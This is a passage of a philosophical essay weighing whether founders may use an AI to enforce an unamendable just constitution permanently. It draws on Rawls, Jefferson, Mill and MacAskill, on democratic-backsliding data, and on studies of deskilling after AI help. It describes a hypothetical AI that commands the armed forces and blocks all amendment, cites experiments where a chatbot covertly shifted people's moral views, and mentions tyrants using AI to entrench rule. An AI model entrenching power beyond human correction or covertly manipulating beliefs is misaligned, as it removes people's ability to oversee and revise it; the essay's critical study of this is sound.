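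Ferrara challenged this view with an example of six generations that each remake the system of government, one abolishing the presidency and another the upper house. Gosseries agrees that such upheaval could be bad, because it would be expensive and nobody would dare to make large investments. But he denies that any of the six would have acted illegitimately. He thinks a generation can have good reasons to follow the amending rules it inherited without owing obedience to the people who wrote them. He also describes the opposite case, in which generation after generation keeps an inefficient and possibly unfair system that an unwise first generation set up.

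Gosseries helps the founders' case most by distinguishing three things that people often confuse: a generation can ensure that its successors inherit certain institutions, constrain what they do with them, and claim that they ought to feel bound by its decisions. He thinks that justice requires the first, that there may be a case for some of the second, and that nobody is entitled to the third.

The founders ensure that the woman inherits working courts by funding the courts, training judges and leaving the stock of capital at 100. They constrain her when the AI refuses to certify her amendment. They claim authority over her if they say she ought to accept the refusal because the people chose the charter. The duty of just savings clearly covers funding the courts and training judges. If the lock opened when she came of age, she would still have received everything the founders had ensured.

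The founders can't reliably ensure that she inherits the courts without constraining the people who live between them and her. The protective case for rigid constitutions rests on this point. The AI has to constrain the tenth generation to protect the eleventh, and the eleventh to protect the twelfth. A permanent lock therefore constrains every generation for the sake of the next, and none ever gets to use its institutions as it sees fit.

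The distinction still helps, because the need to ensure an inheritance justifies only the constraints that help ensure it. If the tenth generation adopted a parliamentary system or preferred leisure to income, the eleventh would still inherit just institutions, so protecting that inheritance gives the founders no reason to prevent either choice. Even when the founders can justify a constraint, they can't also claim that the woman owes them obedience.

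### Does silence count as consent?

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation is to another as one independent nation is to another, so enforcing a constitution beyond the lifetime of the generation that made it is "an act of force, and not of right". He considered the reply that later people are free as long as they can repeal what they dislike. He thought the power to repeal wasn't enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation would often keep a majority from getting its way. By his standard, even an ordinary amending clause gives the living too little control, and the founders' charter doesn't have one.

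A constitution can, however, bind people who have not consented to it. *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?* (2016) points out that Jefferson's own scheme, in which every constitution lapses after nineteen years unless a majority renews it, still leaves some citizens under laws they never agreed to. Some reach voting age just after the vote, and others vote against the constitution and lose. If the woman objected only to not having consented, her complaint would apply to every government that has ever existed, so it has to be that she can't do anything about the charter.

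In his 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison feared that constitutions with an expiry date would encourage factions and might leave the country temporarily without a government. He also argued, as the founders could, that the living owe the dead a debt for the improvements they inherit, and can discharge it only by carrying out the wishes that came with them. By this argument, perhaps the woman should accept the terms on which the founders supplied the excellent courts she enjoys.

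But the founders say they were fulfilling a duty. Someone who repays a loan can't attach conditions to the money, because it already belongs to the lender. If the founders owed the woman just institutions, they can't demand that she give up her say in how those institutions work in return. Madison's argument applies only to what the founders gave her beyond what they owed. Even there, he insisted that the burdens on the living must not exceed the benefits they had received, so someone would have to weigh those benefits against a burden that never ends.

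Madison relied mainly on tacit consent. He held that people agree to established laws by not objecting to them, and that we may assume they agree wherever "no positive dissent appears". That assumption is reasonable in a country where dissent can lead to change. If a large majority could repeal a law and nobody tries, most people are probably content with it. But the woman's neighbours may stay silent about the charter because objecting is pointless. The founders can't tell whether the neighbours are content or resigned, so they can't treat the silence as evidence of consent.

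The political philosopher Víctor Muñiz-Fraticelli gives a more radical answer in *The Problem of a Perpetual Constitution* (2009). In a passage that Tremmel quotes, he argues that "the people" can't exist before a norm gives it authority. Without such a norm, there are only individuals who impose their will on others. The people and the norm come into existence together. If so, the woman's generation can't appeal to popular sovereignty against the constitution, because the constitution is what makes it part of a sovereign people.

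Tremmel objects that this treats a people as a single uniform thing and ignores that its members keep changing. A simpler objection is that the founders created a people by adopting a norm, and the argument doesn't show that the woman's generation couldn't do the same with a different norm. It shows at most that she needs some constitution to speak for a people. Muñiz-Fraticelli also calls a constitution perpetual if it has no expiry date, even if it includes an amendment procedure. His defence of perpetual constitutions therefore covers nearly every constitution now in force, but it doesn't necessarily cover one that a machine will never let anyone amend.

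### When "may not" becomes "cannot"

All these writers had written constitutions in mind, which last only while enough living people go along with them. An unamendable clause has force only if judges uphold it, officials follow the judges, and police and soldiers back the officials. If enough of them refuse, citizens can call an assembly and write a new constitution.

In the 1780s, Americans replaced their first national constitution without following its rule for amendments. The Articles of Confederation required every state to agree to any change, but the new constitution was to take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. If a machine had enforced the Articles, a single state could have kept them in force indefinitely.

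Rawls's limit on amendments assumes a world in which people enforce the law and could refuse to. Judges can use the limit to decide cases, and citizens can use it to understand what they would be doing if they passed a forbidden amendment, but Rawls knew that they could still pass one. The founders' AI does the work of the judges, officials and soldiers, so nobody is left who could refuse. It therefore prevents people from making the changes Rawls thought impermissible, along with a great many he thought permissible.

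A defender of the fulfilment view could ask why it matters that people can't change an institution when the change would be wrong. A bank doesn't injure anyone by buying a vault that robbers can't open. If repealing free speech would wrong later people, why should the woman want it to be possible?

An AI designed to prevent the repeal of free speech would need an interpretation of what counts as repeal. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending as violations of the First Amendment. Rawls considered this a serious mistake, because without such limits the rich can buy more political influence than the poor, and the political liberties lose their fair value. An AI that shared the Court's reading would treat a spending limit as an attack on free speech and block it forever. By Rawls's standards, it would be causing an injustice by enforcing a rule meant to prevent injustice.

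Something is also lost even when the AI interprets the liberty correctly. Rawls distinguished a society that is merely stable from one that is stable for the right reasons, and he hoped citizens would uphold just institutions because they saw that they were just. If people could abolish free speech and don't, its survival is partly their achievement. In the woman's society, free speech would survive even if everyone had stopped caring about it. Someone who has lived under a censor might still think this a small loss.

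The ability to overthrow a constitution is easy to overrate. Revolutions kill many people and often make things worse, so the chance of one is a poor substitute for a workable amending clause, and a modern state with a loyal army can be nearly impossible to overthrow. But people's ability to refuse to cooperate matters even when nobody revolts. A court that depends on officials to carry out its rulings has a reason to reconsider when most of the country rejects them. The founders' AI lacks this check because it doesn't depend on anyone.

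The self-defeat argument therefore succeeds against the founders' charter, because the charter blocks corrections that Rawls himself counts as part of equal political liberty. The founders could avoid most of the argument if their AI blocked only the outright repeal of a basic liberty, and left citizens to decide what the liberties mean and how to organise the government around them. Rawls's limit would support that much, and Ferrara's theory probably would too. Gosseries could accept it as a protection for later generations while denying that the founders had any authority over the woman, but Jefferson would still have called it an act of force.

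## What if the conception of justice that is locked in is mistaken?

An AI that blocked only the outright repeal of a basic liberty would still need a list of the basic liberties and the people entitled to them. The founders could get either list wrong, as many societies before them did. Rawls's later test for a savings principle helps show how much this matters, because it allows people to adopt a rule only if they would want every earlier generation to have followed it. The founders' rule seems to be "lock in the objective you judge just".

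### The founders' rule applied to the past

Rawls's wording, which Picchio quotes, covers earlier generations "no matter how far back in time". So the founders must be happy for every earlier generation to have followed the rule, not just their parents'.

In 336 BC the Athenians feared losing their democracy, because Macedon had beaten them in battle two years earlier. They passed a law that let anyone kill a would-be tyrant without punishment, but Macedon ended the democracy anyway in 322 BC. If the Athenians had owned a machine like the founders', their assembly and juries might still be meeting, but women, slaves and resident foreigners, who together far outnumbered the male citizens, would still have no say in them. Aristotle argued at about this time that some people are slaves by nature and that men are fitter to rule than women. He was replying to people who thought slavery unjust,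 and with the machine in place their objection could never have succeeded.

Someone in the original position doesn't know whether she will be a citizen or a slave, so she would hardly want the Athenians to have followed the founders' rule.

Revolutionary France is a harder case. Its National Convention abolished slavery in the French colonies in February 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802, and it lasted until 1848. If the Convention had locked in its conception of justice, tens of thousands of people in Guadeloupe and French Guiana would not have gone back into slavery. But the Convention did not give women the vote, and French women, who got it in 1944, would still not have it. Most people today would want the Convention to have locked in abolition and left women's suffrage open. The founders' rule doesn't allow that choice, because the Convention judged both abolition and an all-male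 vote to be just.

The rule is also odd because only one generation in any society can follow it. The first generation with a suitable machine settles the matter for everyone after it. If the founders' ancestors had followed the rule, the founders would be living under an ancestral charter instead of writing their own. Mogensen quotes a requirement from Rawls that excludes any principle "reasonable to follow only when others conform to a different one". The founders' rule looks like such a principle, since it appeals to them only because nobody followed it earlier.

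Mogensen suggests that Rawls's later test might work as a filter. The choosers would first discard every principle they wouldn't want earlier generations to have followed, then pick the remaining one that suits them best. His complaint that "want" is unclear matters less here than for savings rates, because on any ordinary reading, a person who might have been an Athenian slave doesn't want Athens to have lasted for ever.

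The founders could answer that the Athenians had no such machine, and so followed no rule about machines. But the test is hypothetical, and probably no real society has ever followed a complete savings schedule either. A better answer would restrict the rule to societies at a certain level of development, much as a savings schedule sets different rates for different levels. Perhaps only a society in the steady-state stage may lock anything in. The Athenians would then have had to decide whether their institutions were just enough to qualify, and many would probably have said yes.

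### "Lock in what is just"

The founders might object that their rule is instead to lock in what is just, and that the Athenians would have broken it. Nobody gives up the rule "punish only the guilty" because juries sometimes convict innocent people. English's point about savings seems to help the founders, since she held that the choosers should assume other generations follow just principles too. If every earlier generation had locked in only what was really just, the choosers could only gain from the rule.

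But each generation can follow the rule only by its own judgement of what is just, which may be mistaken. Juries have the same limit, which is why courts allow appeals. It is also why some people who accept prison for murder reject the death penalty, since a state can release someone it wrongly imprisoned but can't bring back someone it wrongly executed. The harder a decision is to undo, the more this limit matters, and lock-in is an extreme case.

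Rawls's assumption that everyone complies with the chosen principles doesn't rule out locking in a mistaken conception of justice. People comply with a principle when they sincerely try to do what it requires, and they can do that while being wrong about what it requires. The choosers know from their general knowledge that conscientious people have been badly wrong about justice. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls lists reasons why careful people disagree, which he calls the burdens of judgment. The founders also face these burdens, which include complicated evidence, moral concepts that are vague in hard cases, and different life experiences that lead people to weigh things differently.

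The founders can still reply that their method is better than the Athenians'. Anyone who chooses principles without knowing whether he will be a slave will reject slavery, and the founders wrote their charter by reasoning this way. The reply is serious because the original position does expose many historical mistakes. The method's weakness is that people have to think of everything the veil of ignorance should hide.

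### What Rawls himself got wrong

Rawls's 1971 list of what the choosers don't know about themselves included class and talents but not sex, as the philosopher Susan Moller Okin pointed out in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). He added sex to the list in *Political Liberalism*. He may have meant to include it all along, but an AI objective based on the 1971 text would have left it out.

Rawls changed his account of just savings, and according to Picchio he came to call the 1971 appeal to family feeling "defective". His later test treats near and distant generations alike. People's feelings for their descendants usually fade with distance, so an AI that reasoned from the 1971 account might have set aside plenty for the founders' grandchildren and very little for people living five centuries later.

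Rawls even changed the wording of his principles. Picchio notes that when Rawls restated them thirty years later in *Justice as Fairness*, he left out the clause about just savings, though he still discusses the idea in that book. A founder who copied the principles word for word would therefore have bound the AI to save only if they used the earlier book. After the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised his account of liberty in 1973, Rawls also revised the first principle, replacing everyone's right to the most extensive system of equal liberties with a right to a fully adequate one.

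Okin, Hart and English were free to criticise Rawls, and he was free to agree with them. He needed both freedoms even though he thought about justice for longer and more carefully than any founders are likely to.

Rawls later argued, in "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997), that a liberal society should expect its citizens to argue from a family of reasonable conceptions of justice. His own theory was only one of them, though he still thought it the most reasonable. All of them guarantee the basic rights and liberties, give these special priority and ensure that citizens have the means to use them. He expected people to propose new conceptions and drop old ones, and thought it important that they could, because otherwise groups that emerge through social change might never be heard. Founders who lock in only his two principles would permanently fix one conception from this family,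 which goes against Rawls's own view that citizens should be able to propose others.

Still, the core of Rawls's theory hardly changed. From 1971 to 2001 he kept the equal basic liberties and their priority over income, and the features he thought every member of the family shares are fairly close to his original view. So his example gives the founders good reason to lock in less than they did, but it doesn't show that locking in freedom of conscience would be a mistake.

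### Could later people lose what earlier people got right?

MacAskill is less confident than most opponents of lock-in that openness will lead people to correct their moral errors. Openness looks safe partly because stories about past error usually end with somebody correcting it. In *Will MacAskill*, an interview about MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what follows if moral values depend heavily on historical accident. MacAskill replied that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. He concluded that nobody should lock in present Western values, because humanity is probably still a long way from the moral truth.

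Patel then asked MacAskill whether values that came about by accident are likely to be good. MacAskill said he would start by expecting them to be average, but on reflection he thinks they are better than that. He said the abolition of slavery, feminism, liberalism and democracy were all huge gains that might never have happened, and that if history ran again the result would probably be worse. Patel asked whether a long period of further moral reflection would then risk undoing a lucky result. MacAskill answered that moral change isn't a random walk, because good arguments have some influence on what people come to believe, but he admitted that this influence is weak.

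This exchange gives the founders a reason to lock in equal rights. If those rights are partly due to luck, and the force that would bring them back is weak, then leaving them open to revision is dangerous. MacAskill also thinks that technology depends much less on luck than morality does. A society that forgot how to build steam engines would sooner or later have strong economic reasons to reinvent them, but nothing similar guarantees that a society that returned to slavery would abolish it again.

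But luck also shaped the founders' charter. MacAskill suggests that factory farming is a present-day atrocity, and he thinks it might not exist on its present scale if the Industrial Revolution had started in India. Rawls thought cruelty to animals was wrong, but he doubted that people owe animals justice in the strict sense, and his two principles don't mention them. If MacAskill is right, the woman born eighty years later might be able to pass some animal welfare laws, but she couldn't give animals any standing in the charter.

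Keeping everything open also reflects a value judgement. Stein observes in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of the book, that openness and flexibility are often controversial values and that future generations may regret them. They would have good reason to if they lived under a dictator whom a locked-in charter would have stopped. However, a generation can usually still close some questions if it regrets openness, but it can't reopen any if it regrets lock-in.

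### Weighing error against decay

The earlier comparison between a faulty AI and human government can be adapted to weigh these two risks. The AI, which might break down in the earlier version, now works perfectly, but its objective may be unjust. Let $e$ be the chance that the locked-in objective is unjust, $d$ the chance per generation that a society with revisable institutions loses just ones, and $r$ the chance per generation that it recovers them. The figures below are only illustrative.

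Lock-in gives every generation just institutions with probability $1 - e$, for ever. With revisable institutions, the long-run share of generations that live under just ones is $r/(r+d)$, as before. So lock-in does better in the long run only if

$$1 - e > \frac{r}{r+d}, \quad \text{which means} \quad e < \frac{d}{r+d}$$

With the earlier figures of 0.05 for $d$ and 0.20 for $r$, lock-in is the better choice only if $e$ is below 0.20, so the founders would have to be more than 80% sure that their charter is right.

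But people could use the same technology without locking anything in. An AI adviser might warn voters that a bill would weaken the courts, or check the count after a disputed election, and leave every decision to them. If this reduced $d$ to 0.01, revisable institutions would be just about 95% of the time, and the founders would have to be more than 95% sure of their charter to justify locking it in. AI could just as easily help a would-be tyrant, and if that raised $d$ to 0.10, being 67% sure would be enough. So the case for lock-in depends as much on how AI affects ordinary politics as on the quality of the charter.

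The long-run figures conceal a difference between earlier and later generations. If institutions are just to begin with, the chance that they are just $t$ generations later is

$$J_t = \frac{r}{r+d} + \frac{d}{r+d}\,(1 - r - d)^t$$

The table compares this with a lock-in whose chance of error is 0.15.

| Generations after the founders | Revisable, $d$ = 0.05 | Revisable with AI advice, $d$ = 0.01 | Lock-in, $e$ = 0.15 |
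|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 99.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 88.4% | 97.6% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 97.1% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 84.7% | 96.7% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 81.1% | 95.7% | 85.0% |
| Long run | 80.0% | 95.2% | 85.0% |

Without AI advice, locked-in institutions become more likely to be just than revisable ones only in the fifth generation. The woman born eighty years later belongs to about the third, so on these figures she would have had a better chance of living under just institutions if the founders had left them open to revision.

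The founders might also do better by waiting. Suppose that $e$ is 0.15 now but would fall to 0.08 in a generation, because people will have had longer to find the charter's faults. Locking in now gives an 85% chance of justice. Waiting carries a 5% risk that the society loses its just institutions in the meantime, but it still gives roughly 0.95 × 0.92, or 87%. If another generation's thought would then reduce $e$ only from 0.08 to 0.05, waiting again would give about 90% against 92% for locking in at once, so the founders' successors should stop waiting. (The sums ignore recovery, which would favour waiting slightly.)

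So this model doesn't always favour keeping everything open. MacAskill's proposal is similar in spirit, with a long period of reflection before anyone takes a step that might lock values in. But nobody can measure $e$ directly. The founders must estimate it with the same moral judgement that produced the charter, and confident people will tend to estimate it too low.

### What the record shows about decay

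Evidence about $d$ and $r$ is easier to find. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 constitutions in independent states from 1789 to 2006, which lasted 17 years on average. They estimate that half have ended by age 18 and that only 19% reach 50. According to the Cline Center's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a summary of the same scholars' later book, only half last longer than 19 years, the term that Jefferson recommended. The figures vary a lot by region. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones counted 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada, which lasted 43 years on average.

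A country can lose its constitution without losing justice, so these lifespans are not a reliable measure of $d$ and don't show that just institutions rarely outlive the people who set them up. Sweden replaced a 165-year-old constitution in 1974 and remained a democracy. The Dominican Republic went through 29 constitutions from 1844 onwards, and Elkins and colleagues describe its regime as authoritarian throughout. Chile kept the constitution of the dictator Augusto Pinochet, with large amendments, after it returned to democracy. Only about half of all new constitutions came into force within three years of a change of regime.

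Elkins and colleagues found that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70% chance of reaching the age of fifty, while one that is hard to amend has a 13% chance. Their explanation is that when a constitution gets in the way of presidents and other leaders, they usually amend it if they can and may throw it out if they can't. Brazil's constitution of 1934 would have kept President Getúlio Vargas from standing again in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and wrote another.

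The founders could reply that their AI commands the armed forces and would have stopped Vargas, which is probably true if the AI works. They could add that some flexible constitutions survive by yielding to leaders, as when presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got theirs amended so that they could run again. Still, the finding counts against the common assumption that institutions last only if they are hard to change.

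Counts of democracies are closer to what $d$ and $r$ are supposed to measure. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that scores how democratic countries are, found that 46% of democracies had at least one episode of backsliding between 1994 and 2023. That was 54 countries, which implies a total of about 117 democracies. Of the 49 completed episodes, 41 ended in the breakdown of democracy, and 54% of those breakdowns were later reversed.

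Thirty years is roughly a generation, so crude estimates are 41 out of 117, or 0.35, for $d$ and 0.54 for $r$. Democracy would then exist about 61% of the time in the long run, and lock-in would do better if $e$ were below 0.39. These estimates are much more favourable to the founders than the invented figures.

Other researchers think the recoveries are less impressive than they look. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) examined countries that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back. Before 1994, 82% of them kept their restored level of democracy for at least five years, but since then nearly 90% have not. Bianchi and colleagues blame laws and officials left over from the authoritarian period, new leaders who like the powers they inherit, and international conditions less favourable to democracy than before. If only one recovery in ten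 lasts, $r$ falls from 0.54 to about 0.06, and the threshold for $e$ rises to 0.85.

| Basis of the figures | $d$ | $r$ | Long-run share | Lock-in wins if $e$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 0.05 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.20 |
| Invented, with AI advice | 0.01 | 0.20 | 95% | 0.05 |
| V-Dem's counts | 0.35 | 0.54 | 61% | 0.39 |
| V-Dem's counts, lasting recoveries only | 0.35 | 0.06 | 15% | 0.85 |

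The last row deserves little weight because researchers don't even agree about which countries recovered. Somer and McCoy (2026) found that only four of the twenty-five countries that had backslid since 1990 regained their original quality of democracy, and that only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years. Bianchi and colleagues, however, use Sri Lanka as an example of how hard it is to rebuild institutions. They count two lasting recoveries since 1994, Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

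The period was also unusually bad. Of the 99 episodes of backsliding in democracies that V-Dem counted since 1900, 64 began after 1993. Many of the countries involved were young democracies, whereas the founders' institutions are already roughly just, so their own $d$ should be lower than 0.35, but it is unlikely to be negligible. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found 44 countries becoming less democratic in 2025. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and democracy has already broken down in 15 of the 28. For the first time in more than fifty years, the report also no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, a change few people writing in 1995 would have predicted.

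V-Dem's evidence also suggests that $r$ isn't constant. Countries that recover usually do so within about five years. With the possible exception of Bolivia, none has returned to its earlier level of democracy after a decline lasting more than a decade. A society that doesn't recover early may have almost no chance later, in which case the long-run share for revisable institutions is lower than the formula implies.

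A more basic problem is that these data record whether countries regained elections and courts they used to have, which can happen in a few years. Recovering from a moral mistake can take much longer, because people first have to discover it. Aristotle replied to critics of slavery more than two thousand years before most of the world abolished it. If the founders' charter contains an error of that kind, the relevant $r$ could be tiny, and revisable institutions might stay unjust for a very long time. But lock-in would keep institutions unjust for ever, so even a tiny $r$ is better than none when the charter is wrong.

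No comparable data exist for $e$ itself. By present standards, nearly every society before the twentieth century would have locked in a serious injustice, so for them $e$ was close to 1. It may be much lower today, because people have corrected many of those mistakes and kept a record of how. A founder could reasonably think that 0.39 is a fair estimate, or that it is far too high. It would be much harder to defend an estimate below 0.05, which she needs if AI advice works well without a lock.

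### What the model leaves out

In the model, a society is either just or unjust, so a charter that gets the rules on campaign spending wrong counts as no better than one that permits slavery. Suppose instead that a just society scores 1, a tyranny scores 0 and a society with the campaign-spending error scores 0.9. If the charter has a 30% chance of containing that error and no worse one, lock-in scores 0.97 on average, compared with 0.80 for revisable institutions that alternate between justice and tyranny. Founders who were sure that any mistake would be small could therefore accept a high $e$. But people who benefit from an injustice are badly placed to judge its size, and an Athenian citizen might have scored his city at 0.9 even though it held slaves.

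The lock might also fail. A war could destroy the system, or a fault could leave it enforcing half of the charter. A complete failure would free people from an unjust charter. But if the charter was just, people would have to start running their courts again after several generations without practice, and $r$ might be lower than it was before anyone built the system.

Somebody else might lock in an objective if the founders don't. MacAskill told Patel that better technology makes it easier for a ruling ideology to entrench itself, giving the example of a world government that used AI to preserve communism indefinitely. Suppose that in each generation there is a 2% chance that a tyrant uses AI to make his rule permanent. The expected share for revisable institutions then falls towards zero instead of settling at 80%, because every generation runs the risk and none can recover from it. The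 chance of escaping for fifty generations is only about 36%. This is probably the founders' best argument from the model, but it supports anything that stops a tyrant from locking in his objective, and a permanent charter is only one way to do that.

Finally, the model averages over generations, and Rawls refused to justify one generation's losses by another's gains. In the comparison without AI advice, the first four generations after the founders have a worse chance of justice under lock-in, and every later generation has a better one. A utilitarian would add up the results and choose lock-in, because the later generations are far more numerous. Rawls rejected that reasoning when it meant the poor had to save at crushing rates, and he would presumably reject it here. But leaving institutions open also harms people, because some will live under tyrants whom a lock would have stopped. Rawls's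 refusal to average doesn't by itself settle which group has the stronger complaint.

His assumption that everyone complies does more to separate them. Just institutions decay mostly because people break the principles their society agreed on, as Vargas did, so under this assumption $d$ nearly disappears from the choosers' comparison of the two rules. Honest error remains, because a generation can follow the founders' rule faithfully and still lock in slavery. Unlike a tyrant's victims, the slaves in a locked-in Athens could not object that those responsible for their condition had broken the agreed principles.

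The founders can fairly reply that real people do break principles, and that designing institutions as if they didn't would be reckless. But this moves the argument into nonideal theory, where Rawls tolerates an injustice only if it is necessary to avoid a greater one. The founders would have to show that only a permanent lock could prevent the tyranny they fear, and that whatever injustice their charter contains is smaller than that tyranny, even though they don't yet know what the injustice is.

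## Do people keep the ability to judge institutions that an AI maintains?

If the founders' charter contains an injustice they missed, someone born later has to notice it. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argued that people who live under a perfect ruler become steadily worse at this kind of thinking. He was answering a common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if someone could guarantee a good despot.

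Mill assumes for the sake of argument that a despot could provide good laws, honest judges and light taxes. He considers this an enormous concession, because the despot would have to know what every official in every district was doing, with only twenty-four hours in a day. An AI that ran as thousands of copies wouldn't have that problem, so the founders' arrangement is closer to Mill's imaginary despotism than any king's rule was.

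Mill objects that few subjects will bother to think when their thoughts can have no effect, or train for work that nobody will let them do. They end up knowing roughly as much about public affairs as people know about tools they have never handled. They also stop caring about their country, because they can do nothing for it. Mill expects some ability to survive, since families and businesses still need running, scientists carry on, and officials learn their trade, though in the founders' society machines have replaced most of the officials.

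This causal claim is testable in principle. If Mill is right, the woman born eighty years later will know less about courts than the founders did and care less about justice, even though nobody has hidden anything from her. He thought the decline would take "a few generations". His evidence is thin. He blames the mild rule of Augustus for the Romans' submission to Tiberius, and he treats the stagnation of Asia, a prejudice of his time, as an established fact.

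The claim also combines two causes. People under a good despot get less practice at judging public affairs, and they have less reason to practise because their judgement changes nothing. Recent experiments with AI provide evidence mostly about the first cause.

### What happens to a skill when an AI does the work

The best-known study concerns doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it in the three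 months after.

The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 of these examinations, so a drop of six percentage points in a few months is alarming. But the AI may not have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than they had found before the AI was introduced. That might mean the patients had changed as well as the doctors, although the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way.

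By contrast, a newer trial found no significant difference in either experienced or inexperienced doctors' detection rates before and after a period of using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 examinations. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients at the start and 27.2% at the end. For the inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. However, three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the group had gained more than a year's experience by then, which could hide a loss of skill.

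Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have become less attentive only while they had the AI to rely on, and that the effect fades without it. That would be good news for hospitals but wouldn't help the woman, because she always has her AI. The doctors in both studies had also learned their skill before they started using AI, whereas she would have to acquire hers in a society that has no practical need for it.

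Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people at that earlier stage. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used, and gave half of them an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster.

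The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the AI had typically run into three errors and fixed them themselves, while those with it had run into one. This is probably the most relevant detail for the founders, because judging an institution largely means looking for its faults. But the trial covered only about an hour's work, and Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question.

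AI help may also make people less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some of them had an assistant built on GPT-5 that had been given the answers. After ten or fifteen minutes the researchers removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The table gives the results for those three problems.

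| Task | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, control group | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but weak participants who had the AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment tested everyone before anyone could use the AI, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping also shrank and may have been due to chance. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether they would still have done worse the next day.

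### How much this says about judging a court

Citizens rarely find out whether they have judged an institution well. A laboratory can confirm that a growth a doctor missed was an adenoma, but no laboratory can confirm that a court weighed free speech correctly against security. Civic competence is therefore harder to acquire than technical skills such as detecting adenomas, and people may be slower to notice that they have lost it.

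On the other hand, people can judge many things they can't do themselves. A diner can tell that soup is too salty without knowing how to cook. The woman could see that the courts treat her neighbours unfairly even if she couldn't run a trial. But some faults are visible only to people who understand the work. She could tell that her tax bill had risen, but she couldn't tell whether the tax system served the poorest without knowing what other systems would have done for them.

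Direct evidence about moral and civic judgement is scarce. Philosophers have worried for more than a decade about "moral deskilling", in which technology takes away people's chances to notice what is morally at stake and decide what to do. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that most of the literature on this is conceptual and narrative, with very little measurement.

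In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their views and four with one that wasn't. The first chatbot moved their ratings in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Participants didn't realise that it was trying to persuade them, and they found both chatbots equally likeable. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggests that people give way partly because they see an AI that explains its moral verdicts as an unbiased reasoner.

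Neither experiment measured a loss of ability, and a chatbot can influence someone's conclusions without weakening her reasoning. But both give some support to the worry that the woman's approval of the charter means little if the AI shaped that approval.

### AI that makes people think

The founders could hope for the opposite result, since their AI might be better than human teachers at teaching people to reason. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who used AI during their first training performed better in later examinations. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so it is weak evidence.

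In the experiments that found harm, people who asked the AI for hints or explanations did better than those who had it do the work. In Liu's second experiment, 61% of the people with the AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. The groups of programmers who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, while the groups that left the coding or debugging to the AI averaged between 24% and 39%. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints or explanations may have scored higher because they were more diligent. Each group of programmers also had only two to seven people.

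*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. But the amount of reasoning they had still done themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they had asked.

A teaching AI could therefore refuse to give answers until a pupil had tried. Liu and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by Hamsa Bastani and others in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse once they lost access to it. A version that guided students instead of giving them answers reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. So the trial gives more support to the idea that careful design can limit the harm than to the idea that AI tutors raise competence.

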